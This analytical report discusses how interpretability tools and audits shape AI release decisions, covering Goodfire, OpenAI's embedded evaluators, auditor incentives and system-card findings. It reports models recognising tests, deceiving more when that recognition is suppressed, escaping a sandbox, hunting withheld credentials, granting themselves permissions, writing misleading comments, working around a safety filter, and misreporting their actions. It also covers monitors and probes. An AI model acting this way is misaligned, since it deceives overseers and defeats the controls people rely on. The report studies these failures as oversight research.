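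Existing evidence suggests that opacity is most likely to be a barrier to deployment when the system itself makes a decision that someone can challenge, its mistakes take a long time to show, and someone other than the team that wants it must approve it. All three conditions apply to a language model that refuses mortgages and to a complex model that a bank wants to use in calculating its capital. The case is weaker for automated trading. Banks do restrict it, but losses appear quickly, so a bank can learn a good deal from a trial with strict limits.

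These uses are a small part of all AI use, so interpretability could remove the barrier completely and barely change the national adoption rate. The effect on harm could be much larger, because banks would be giving up the loan officer's check in the cases where mistakes are hardest to notice afterward.

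## Interpretability sold as assurance

Companies that can't explain their own AI systems can pay someone else to try. Lenders have bought explanation software for years, and investors have put over $200 million into Goodfire, which examines the internals of models. The worry about false confidence is serious if buyers mainly want reassurance, but if they mainly want to find faults, interpretability companies have a good commercial reason to make tools that work.

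### What Goodfire sells

Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Goodfire raised $7 million in its first round and, less than a year after its founding, $50 million in a second round that included Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion from investors including Salesforce and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports.

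Goodfire's early pitch was close to the first step of the claim, that opacity makes gatekeepers hesitate. When it announced its first funding round, the company called black-box models a serious challenge for "safe and reliable deployment". It cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders had experienced at least one negative consequence from unintended model behavior. That figure is a good reason to look for faults, but it doesn't show that opacity had delayed anyone, because those leaders' companies were already using AI.

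By 2026 the pitch was more about building better models. Goodfire describes its platform as a "model design environment" with two main uses. One is shaping how a model behaves, through training that developers can inspect and monitors that run while the model is in use. The other is scientific discovery, in which researchers try to learn patterns that a model has picked up and they don't yet know about. A biologist who buys the tools for discovery doesn't have to reassure anyone who approves deployments.

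Customers can also use Silico, an AI agent that does interpretability research. They give it a goal, such as finding out why a model made an unexpected prediction, and it plans and runs experiments, then returns results they can inspect. Its tools include probes, sparse autoencoders and data attribution, which traces a behavior to the training examples that caused it.

Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models with their training data, described one use of this approach in September 2026. Developers often train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the model can pick up unwanted habits along with the intended ones. Goodfire used Ai2's data to predict how training would change a model's behavior, traced unwanted behavior to individual examples, and tested repairs that kept the broader improvements. The account is good publicity for both organizations, but a repair is fairly easy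 to check by seeing whether the unwanted behavior goes away. Most customers of closed models couldn't trace and repair behavior this way because they don't have the training data or the model's internals.

### OpenAI's offer and the researchers inside

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The acquisition price they explored was more than four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. "More valuable"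 could mean more useful to the world or worth more money.

The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to find faults, since it had just lost control of its own agents and behavioral tests had not prevented this. This is some of the best commercial evidence for the opposing path, in which buyers seek interpretability because something has gone wrong.

But a high price doesn't show that the tools work. During the talks, Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons had divided the field. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at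 the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Cammarata may well believe what he wrote, but his employer still benefits if the essay leaves customers more confident than Hilton thinks they should be.

Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire*, relayed news of the talks to German readers on November 16. The same day, OpenAI announced that Goodfire's researchers would work inside the company, monitoring training runs, debugging models and working on alignment. Three other organizations joined the same program: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; and Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI behavior.

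OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes all four as independent evaluators of its models and safeguards. But under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes the extra help.

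This kind of contract work could make OpenAI's models safer. But it is a poor basis for public confidence, because an outsider who hears that Goodfire "assessed" a model could easily assume Goodfire had determined whether the model was safe.

### Explainability vendors and the wider market

Banks and insurers have long been able to buy simpler products. Fiddler, for example, sells software that computes feature attributions and tracks changes in a model's performance. Zest AI sells lenders underwriting models and tools that produce reasons for refusing a loan. These products meet a legal need that Goodfire's mostly don't. A refusal notice has to list factors such as debt or income, and a sparse autoencoder doesn't produce that list. FinRegLab found only some of these tools reliable, so a lender has to test a product before trusting it.

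Guide Labs, which launched a platform called Clarity in June 2026, designs language models to be interpretable from the start. Co-founder Julius Adebayo had earlier used sanity checks to expose misleading explanations of image classifiers. Building the explanation into the model could avoid some errors that come from adding one later. But a company that sells both the model and its explanation has more to lose if the explanation makes the model look bad.

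The broader market for AI assurance includes bias audits, security tests, certification and insurance. In 2024 the British government estimated that 524 firms in the United Kingdom sold AI assurance and that together they generated about £1 billion a year. Only 84 of them specialized in it. These figures are weak evidence of demand for interpretability, because most assurance work doesn't involve looking inside a model.

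A certificate can also cover something other than what a buyer cares about most. Goodfire has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, which checks whether a company's controls for protecting data worked over a period of months. It publishes a summary and lets customers request the full report. A hospital about to send Goodfire its patients' records has good reason to want that report, but the audit doesn't test whether Goodfire's interpretations are correct.

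Insurance is different because the insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI that performs worse than promised. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often a system fails and how much each failure costs. For a model that makes thousands of similar decisions a day, a record of past errors is usually better evidence than an explanation of the model. Interpretability would be more useful for rare failures with no record, but insurers tend to limit or exclude cover for losses they can't estimate.

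### What buyers are paying for

The table sorts purchases by purpose and shows how a buyer might discover that the product doesn't work.

| Purpose | Example | How the buyer might discover a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Tracing bad behavior to training examples | The repair doesn't work |
| Cutting monitoring costs | Probes that screen conversations | Checks on conversations the probe let through |
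| Meeting a rule | Reasons for refusing a loan | Tests of the reasons, or a complaint |
| Reassuring a customer | An audit report or certificate | Possibly only after something goes wrong |

The worry about false reassurance applies most directly when companies buy interpretability tools to satisfy a rule or a customer. A lender that must give reasons in its refusal notices can send them whether or not the reasons are accurate, and a vendor can win a customer with an audit that missed a serious flaw. A developer that buys a tool to find faults will probably stop paying for it if it keeps missing them.

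A cheaper monitor can make a system either safer or more dangerous. A probe reads activations that the model has already computed, so it costs far less than the usual alternative, a second language model that reads every conversation. If the second model is as capable as the first, it can double the cost of running the system.

Suppose a model costs $10 million a year to run, so that a second model reading everything would add another $10 million. The developer could instead spend $100,000 on a probe that picks out the most suspicious 5% of conversations, and $500,000 on having the second model read those. The total is $600,000. Now suppose the probe picks out 80% of the harmful conversations and the second model recognizes 90% of the harmful ones it reads:

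share of harmful conversations caught = 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

If the developer would otherwise have had no monitor, this is a very large gain. If it would otherwise have paid for the second model to read everything, the share of harmful conversations that get through rises from 10% to 28%, and the developer would have to cut use of the model by about 64% to keep total harm the same. These numbers are invented, but they show why a buyer has to specify what a monitor will replace, as well as look at the vendor's figures for detection and cost, to judge whether it makes a deployment safer.

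OpenAI may have brought in Goodfire only to debug its models, but it also announced the arrangement. The announcement may reassure customers even if the debugging finds nothing useful.

### Do explanations bring in sales?

No vendor appears to have published good evidence that explanations increased a customer's sales or shortened procurement. Goodfire's valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed two Goodfire staff, describes "real enterprise deployments", but these are deployments of Goodfire's tools and don't show that any customer released its own model sooner by using them.

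A vendor could fairly easily test whether interpretability speeds deployment by making a system seem trustworthy. An AI company selling a loan model to several hundred banks could include a white-box report in a random half of its sales pitches, then compare how many banks in each group bought the model and how long they took. It would also need to record whether the banks that got the report skipped any of their own tests. Vendors have much less reason to record skipped tests than to measure sales, since a good sales result would help them sell more reports.

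Explanations may have an effect even though such evidence is missing. Sales teams may keep their results private, and buyers often weigh price, security and performance as well. But McKinsey's promise of higher revenue and Amodei's hope for a commercial advantage remain predictions.

### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason not to upset it. On purely financial grounds, the auditor should report a serious fault only if:

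income lost by reporting < chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $2 million a year from a developer for the next three years, and would lose all $6 million by reporting a fault. If there is a 10% chance that people will later discover the fault and blame the auditor, reporting it is in the auditor's financial interest only if the blame would cost more than $60 million. A small firm worth $30 million can't lose that much, so the chance would have to be above 20%.

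Most auditors care about more than money, and few would lie outright. Pressure to please clients is more likely to affect which questions they ask. An auditor can keep a client happy by agreeing to examine only the parts of a system that the client is comfortable showing, and then report truthfully on those parts.

Defenders of private auditing reply that the market can correct this. An auditor who approves a dangerous model may lose its reputation and its other clients, and courts may make it pay for the harm. Giving outside researchers access would let them repeat the auditor's work, making a mistaken approval more likely to be exposed. Someone other than the audited company could also choose and pay the auditor.

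Good evidence supports combining some of these remedies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

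A second visit can expose a pollution auditor's false report, because two people who measure the same chimney should get about the same reading. Nobody has an equally reliable instrument for detecting deception in a language model. If one auditor finds no sign of deception and another later does, the first can plausibly blame the tools. Reputation and liability also deter bad audits least when the risk is a rare disaster, because an auditor may collect fees for years before a hidden fault causes harm, and the harm may far exceed what the auditor could pay.

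Goodfire has its own conflicts of interest. One of its investors, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, whose models Goodfire now examines, and OpenAI recently explored buying Goodfire. These interests may bias Goodfire in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. OpenAI's rules for the program include disclosure of conflicts and "cool-off periods", which in auditing usually restrict people from moving between an auditor and the company it examined.

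### How much access the assessors get

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need to see much more than the finished product. They have often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then, a model that can cause serious harm may have been running inside the company for months. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. The risk also depends on things a tester can't learn from the model alone, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

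Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. Apollo has six people and four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

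The terms Mowshowitz quotes give Apollo some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

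Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo had already used its right to speak about such limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo won't be able to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. A careful reader can therefore learn that an inconclusive report doesn't mean the models are safe. Without that right, OpenAI could have limited the inspection and still advertised that one had taken place.

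Access alone doesn't give an assessor power over a release. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public. It also warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the developers' decisions.

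## Interpretability findings in decisions to release frontier models

Developers' past decisions to release or hold back models give some idea of how much an interpretability finding can influence them. Anthropic has left the fullest record, because it has included white-box results in its system cards since September 2025. Most of those results added to what the company knew about a model but did not visibly change its decision about release.

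### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. To the company's knowledge, nobody had done this before for a frontier language model. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests that tempted the model to misbehave, the features that strengthened most between the two versions included ones for fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. Training had apparently made the model more alert to signs that a situation was artificial.

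A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave worse in real use. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers ran 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model wrote that the situation looked like a test more than 80% of the time, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing tests, one at a time. Suppressing some of them did not change the misbehavior rate. Suppressing most of the others raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Suppressing random features caused no misbehavior, so the rise was not simply due to disturbing the model. Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any interference.

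A perfect score can therefore be misleading. No failures in 100 independent trials would normally put the failure rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, only the scenarios it didn't recognize are evidence about real use, and there were fewer than 20 of those. A perfect score on 20 trials is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%.

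Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The company concluded that recognizing tests explained some but not all of the model's improvement over earlier ones. In separate tests about financial crimes, suppressing the same kinds of signals produced no misbehavior.

Behavioral tests alone would very probably have led to the same decision, and nothing suggests that Anthropic would have delayed the release without the white-box work. The behavioral tests had already revealed the problem, because the model often wrote that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. The white-box work added a fairly reassuring estimate of how much worse the model might behave. However, the difference between 9 and 11 failures in 100 could easily be chance,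 and suppressing one signal may leave others that let the model recognize a test.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic at first used interpretability mainly to investigate problems it had found in other ways. For Claude Opus 4.5, it used interpretability to follow up on isolated cases in which the model had deceived people by omission. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it experimented with several interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior.

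Anthropic went much further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026 but did not make generally available. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a new step before staff could use the model widely. Training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so the company kept it out of its own coding tools for 24 hours while teams ran about a dozen quick checks. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as a version seemed ready. One check repeated the behavioral tests while suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, and wider internal use began on February 24.

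The review missed the worst behavior. Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. A tester asked one version to break out of a secured computer. It did, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure public websites. Other versions searched for login credentials that staff had withheld, or hid what they had done. Anthropic later concluded that reviewers had not tested the long working sessions that most worried the company, and that the 24-hour limit had encouraged them to look for blatant failures.

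This is the closest case in the record to false reassurance from a review that included interpretability. But white-box work was only one part of the review, the behavioral tests missed the same problems, and the review delayed internal use by a day. Staff later often gave Mythos Preview more freedom and less supervision than they had given earlier models. This is the risk compensation that Peltzman described in drivers, but it came from the model's record of reliable behavior rather than from an explanation of its internals.

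White-box analysis helped Anthropic understand some of the incidents. In one, the model accidentally saw an answer it was not allowed to look up, then submitted it with a wider margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Features linked to cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, but the model had also written out its reason for widening the margin, so anyone reading the transcript could have caught it. The analysis was more informative in another incident, where the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and made the exploit delete itself afterward. The model had added a comment giving a harmless reason for the deletion, but an early version of Anthropic's tool for turning activations into text described it as a cleanup to avoid detection.

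Such readings can be ambiguous. When a safety filter blocked one of its commands, the model planned a way around the filter, and features for secrecy and rule-breaking became active. But the text tool's output suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. As in Charbel-Raphaël's example of a network that responds to pictures of guns, an active secrecy feature doesn't show what the model is trying to do.

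Interpretability did change how Anthropic trained the model. During training, an automated system looked for transcripts in which features linked to deception, unsafe behavior or distress were unusually active, and researchers reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged case, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, so a behavioral check would probably have passed it. But rewarding the model for doing something it internally represented as wrong might have taught it to ignore other restrictions.

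Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that it found this way, though it doesn't say how often. It never trained the model directly on the feature readings, so it avoided the mistake Amodei had warned about, in which a developer teaches a model to pass the scan. The researchers struggled to trace the model's reckless behavior to general internal mechanisms, but had some success simply by searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of that behavior.

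They also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this. They found them in about 29% of conversations in the main behavioral tests, but in only seven of about 2,700 replies in a sample of real coding work. Anthropic considered 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe that it understood the model's behavior in unusual situations reasonably well.

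Here the company used a white-box result as reassurance, but how reassuring it is depends on whether one counts conversations or whole investigations. A single investigation could contain dozens of conversations, and most investigations contained at least some sign of suspicion. Some of those signs may have come from conversations late in an investigation that discussed the test openly.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, not because of these findings. The company offered it only to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes it as the first model other than GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. Tests of its hacking ability were enough to justify that decision. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview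 its best-aligned model so far, so the alignment findings alone would probably not have prevented a public release.

### Opus 4.7 and later Claude models

Nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. By then, white-box analysis was a routine part of Anthropic's assessments. In the main behavioral tests, fewer than 1% of transcripts mentioned evaluation, according to allthings.how. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal recognition of tests, deceptive behavior increased more than in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it.

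Anthropic had also asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. The review, quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, noted that the company had disclosed the finding, but that staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure".

Opus 4.7 is the best test on record of whether a worrying white-box finding can stop a release, because behavioral tests alone would have raised much less concern. Anthropic may have had good reasons to go ahead. Deception may still have been rare after the increase, and customers don't suppress a model's internal signals. But the experiment was meant to show how the model might act when it believes a situation is real, and customers will use it in real situations. Anthropic released the model despite an unsettling explanation of its behavior, which also counts against the idea that developers need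 a reassuring explanation before they will release a model.

Much the same happened with later models. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" related to the model recognizing tests, and improvements on most measures. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's honesty about its limits, but argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognizes tests. It also objects that most of the evaluators were AI models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

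Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 after finding internal signs that the model was aware of breaking the rules when it acted recklessly. The company also released Sonnet 5 after finding that the model's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

The findings for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, are harder to interpret. Another AI model scored each test transcript from 1 to 10 on whether internal readings showed that the tested model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the readings connected this suspicion to something the tested model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable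 with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which included suspicion that had no effect.

cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without one, readers can't tell how far to discount good results. If the model always behaved well when suspicion affected its choices, 43% of the tests would be uninformative, and the true failure rate would be about 1.75 times the measured one. If suspicion made little difference, the two rates would be about the same. Anthropic could narrow this range by suppressing the model's recognition of tests and publishing the results, as it did for Sonnet 4.5.

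### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped a release over the kind of behavior that interpretability researchers worry about, apparently without using their tools. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

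Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the limits of what users had authorized and the other whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Both evaluations could be entirely behavioral, since they concern what the model does and says. OpenAI cited no white-box finding among its reasons, and it did not announce its work with Goodfire until November.

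In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that OpenAI had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. He credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Astra both showed more deception than earlier models in some tests, but only OpenAI's model was not released. The companies have different standards, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse. Release committees may also give more weight to misbehavior that is unprompted. When misbehavior appears only after researchers have altered the model's activations, people who want to release the model can argue that the alteration caused it.

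### How the cases turned out

The table sorts the cases by outcome. The last column is a judgment based on the reasons the developers gave.

| Outcome | Case | Main reason | Would behavioral tests alone have led to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release stopped | GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions | Yes, as far as is known |
| General release stopped | Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Yes |
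| Internal use delayed by a day | Mythos Preview | Signs of unusual ability during training | Yes |
| Training changed | Mythos Preview | Problems flagged by internal features | Probably not for all of them |
| Safeguards added | Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Risk of misuse in biology and cybersecurity | Yes |
| Finding only reported | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5.2 | Developer judged the risk acceptable | Yes |

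Mythos Preview's training is the only case in which white-box findings clearly changed what a developer did. It is evidence for the opposing path, in which interpretability exposes faults and developers repair them. No developer has said that it released a model sooner because of such findings. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a case of either kind.

The public record probably omits some of interpretability's benefits, because companies publish little about the models they abandon. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available, and outsiders know far more about it than about GPT-6.1 Astra. Repairs made during training are also easy to overlook, because the fault may be gone by the time a system card appears.

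There could also be cases of false reassurance that don't appear in the record. A system card lists the evidence about a model but usually not how much each piece mattered to the people who approved it. The Sonnet 4.5 card could look the same even if a committee had been nervous about the model until it saw the results of the suppression experiment. Nearly all the white-box cases also come from Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability and has a commercial interest in appearing careful. Other developers might react differently to the same findings.

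### Probes that filter out misuse

Interpretability has a more direct effect on releases when developers build probes into filters that catch misuse, such as attempts to write malware. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that such probes were running in public versions of Gemini. They had to develop new probe designs because existing ones worked on short inputs but failed on long ones. The same month, Anthropic researchers described a filter that combined probes with separate classifiers and used about a fortieth as much computation as their baseline.

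Filters have allowed Anthropic to offer its most capable models much more widely. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's hacking ability, but by September it was offering a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model, except that Fable, the general version, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that these safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Organizations that want to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply.

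To the extent that these safeguards use probes, interpretability speeds deployment by reducing a risk as well as by making a model seem trustworthy. Trust in the safeguards is also easier to justify than trust in a scan for deception, because a developer can write thousands of harmful requests, count how many get past the filter, and pay outsiders to look for more.

Even a good filter can increase total harm, because without it the developer might not have released the model to the public. Suppose that after a general release, criminals make 10,000 attempts a month to get serious help with hacking, and the filter stops all but 100 of them. If the developer had limited the model to vetted partners, perhaps only five would have succeeded. The filter prevents 9,900 successful attempts a month compared with an unfiltered release, but the general release still allows 95 more than the restricted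 one. Whether the general release is worthwhile depends on how much everyone else gains from the model, how much damage each successful attempt does, and how soon criminals could get similar help elsewhere.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, leaves the company largely free to decide how much weight to give interpretability. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks from its models and to address whether the models have crossed certain capability thresholds. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last report, it must also explain how the new model changes the analysis. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on that point.

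As the Mythos Preview card describes them, none of these duties makes a release depend on a white-box result. The decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not come from the policy. Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap under the policy, but treats its items as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as conditions for release.

Interpretability matters more in the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the company's alignment assessment. White-box analysis is a regular part of these assessments, so a clean result can help support a low risk rating. The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the behavioral results are weaker evidence than they look, and the argument depends more on the white-box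 tools.

In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of safety testing before release. Requiring an audit would not have changed the outcome for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic did the analysis, published a worrying result and released the model. A stronger commitment would specify in advance how large an increase in deception would delay a release. That would make it harder for developers to treat reassuring results as a reason to release a model while treating worrying ones as a topic for further research.

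## Interpretability claims in lobbying and public policy

If developers don't decide in advance which findings should delay a release, lawmakers can decide for them. Investors, campaigners and the White House have all made claims about interpretability in debates over how strictly governments should regulate AI.

### The claim that the black box was solved

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter about AI regulation. The letter mentioned the "black box" problem, that nobody can see why a model reaches its conclusions, and said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", but didn't name any of them. The signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* from If Anyone Builds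 It.

The firm's defense of open-source AI depended on this claim. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, prepared for a Senate forum that December, Casado (2023), a partner at the firm, argued that heavy regulation is unnecessary when developers publish their code, because thousands of outsiders can search it for flaws. That is reasonable for ordinary software, which people can read, but outsiders can't find a published model's flaws by reading it. Casado addressed this objection in one sentence, stating that the industry had "now solved this problem".

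Andreessen Horowitz also made the claim to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The firm seems to have been sending out stock text, since its *written evidence on Large Language Models* shares long passages with Casado's statement and includes the line "America's AI leadership is crucial", although it was addressed to British peers.

Researchers objected immediately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false, and called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Carmack conceded that it was "clearly incorrect", but said he hadn't proofread the letter and didn't care much about the issue. Casado retracted it too, but according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, he still had it pinned to his Twitter timeline months later. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, there is no known attempt by the firm or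 the signatories to correct the record with either government. More than a year after the letter, more than two dozen researchers, including staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a long paper called *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

This is apparently the policy memo that Stephen Casper blamed on enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders in the passage Charbel-Raphaël quotes. If Casper is right about the cause, a lobbyist used real research to falsely reassure a government, even though the researchers had been clear about how much remained to be done.

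### What happened to the rules

The claim had no visible effect on any rule. Biden had signed his main executive order on AI shortly before the letter, and he did not withdraw the order. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) still described models as black boxes. It listed the difficulty of interpreting them as one reason it was unclear how quickly they should enter high-stakes uses.

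The committee took up parts of a16z's larger argument without its false claim about interpretability. It cited the firm's evidence on market competition, regulatory capture and the danger of ceding commercial advantage to other countries, and asked the government to make competition an explicit aim, which suited the firm. But it also asked for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models, and called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies. Tina Stowell, who chaired the committee, later urged ministers not to limit open-source AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*.

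In Washington, Schumer (2023) told the forum in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, but he made this conditional on how the leading developers build their models. In May 2024, the Senate's roadmap for AI policy still treated black boxes as a possible legal problem. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes the passage.

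The firm was much more successful in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, without relying on the black-box claim. It argued that developers would have to prove their models could never cause harm, when the bill required only "reasonable assurance", and that an emergency shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI, which the bill's author denied. Lovely describes how such claims gained authority as they spread. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li repeated the shutdown claim in an op-ed, Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Li, and OpenAI cited Pelosi. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The firm was one of many opponents, so nobody can say how much its campaign contributed, but the episode shows that a misleading technical claim can spread widely when respected people repeat it. Nobody comparable repeated the claim that the black box was solved,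 perhaps because experts had firmly rejected it.

Andreessen Horowitz has since argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, as the firm's head of AI policy explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. Under that approach, understanding a model before its release matters much less.

### Interpretability as a way to use more AI

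Other people promote interpretability precisely because the problem isn't solved. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a fellow in a program on AI safety policy proposes that the US government should:

- make interpretability a strategic priority in its national plan for AI research
- sign agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to attack systems meant for high-stakes use and repair the weaknesses they find
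- prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI, especially for national security

The fellow wants the government to use AI more widely with "justified confidence", and warns that it may otherwise have to choose between deploying powerful systems it doesn't understand and falling behind. To show that distrust slows adoption, the memo quotes a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders will not adopt AI that routinely fails to work as designed. But the commission was describing unreliable systems, and the adoption record suggests that buyers accept many systems that are opaque but reliable.

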